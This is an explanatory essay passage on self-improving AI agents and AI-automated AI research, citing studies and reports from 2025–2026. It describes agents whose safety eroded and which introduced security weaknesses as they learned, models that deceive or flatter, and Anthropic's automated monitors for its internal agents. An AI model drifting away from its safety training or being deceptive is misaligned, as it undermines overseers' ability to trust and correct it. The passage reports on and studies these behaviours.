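*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of damage in agents that improve through experience, including agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories. Others introduced security weaknesses when they made or reused tools. The first result suggests that the danger illustrated by the imaginary CodeBot, whose refusals weakened as it learned from users, is real. These results show that training can wear off, but they don't show that an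 agent acquires a lasting aim of its own.

Developers can also use AI agents to repair bad behaviour. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that Claude agents had proposed training methods and data to correct ten faults in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' abilities. Anthropic says the best methods also worked on tests withheld from the agents, in simulated hostile conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents would raise its score to 94 and the human researchers would raise it to 68.

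This is good evidence that developers can correct a fault they know how to measure. The withheld tests make simple cheating a less likely explanation, and natural selection had no comparable tests. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public benchmarks already measured them. The agents were also repairing other models, so the experiment did not test whether their own good behaviour would survive long self-training. The result is compatible with that of Shao and colleagues, who show what can happen when nobody is measuring.

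An earlier experiment used agents on a more open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents did better than people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents that shared their findings recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, and cost about $18,000. The problem suited them because they got a numerical score for how well each idea had worked.

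### AI research as a loop

When AI systems help to build their successors, the loop involves a whole company. Anthropic has begun to measure how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It did not work without human involvement in any of the areas measured.

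The figure comes from about 15,000 tasks found in the company's internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and separate Claude models rated how far it was automated. Because Anthropic's own models rated its reliance on them, the rise from February is more informative than the exact level, provided the rating standards stayed the same.

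The percentage gain in speed can differ from the percentage of work that Claude leads. If the 26 per cent of work it leads had taken 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, research would take 74 per cent as long as before, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. If the share were 90 per cent, research would go ten times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, or larger, because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead.

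Other measures have similar problems. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity is unclear. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in June to about $600 in late August. Spending measures how much researchers use the tools, so the rise doesn't establish that they are discovering more.

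People still set the direction of this loop, but they see little of what happens inside it. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check every action before it takes effect and block about one in 47,000. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This is much closer supervision than people had from natural selection, but most of it depends on software detecting the right things.

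*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes ordinary feedback, in which a system's output helps to improve the next version, from *self-sustaining acceleration*. In the latter, AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. A simplified equation shows why the strength of the feedback matters. If A is ability, k is a constant and outside inputs stay fixed, then

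dA/dt = kA^φ

When φ is 0.5, each doubling of ability takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. When φ is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and when it is 1.5, each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. We can't estimate φ from the Anthropic and OpenAI figures, because none of them was measured with people and computing power held fixed. The figures show that there is feedback, but not that it could keep progress accelerating.

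In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind the paper call their numerical estimates "very loose", and say the most uncertain quantity is how much better models speed up improvements in algorithms. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments might end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from a simple simulation. Growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of other sectors. Full automation is a much stronger assumption than Claude leading a quarter of the work under supervision.

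*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit that many such models leave out, the time each trip around the loop takes. If successive doublings took eight months, four, two and so on, there would be infinitely many within 16 months, but the time per loop would have to shrink towards zero. If building and testing each new model takes at least a month, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite in a finite time. Developers could also use that month to examine each new model before it starts work on the next.
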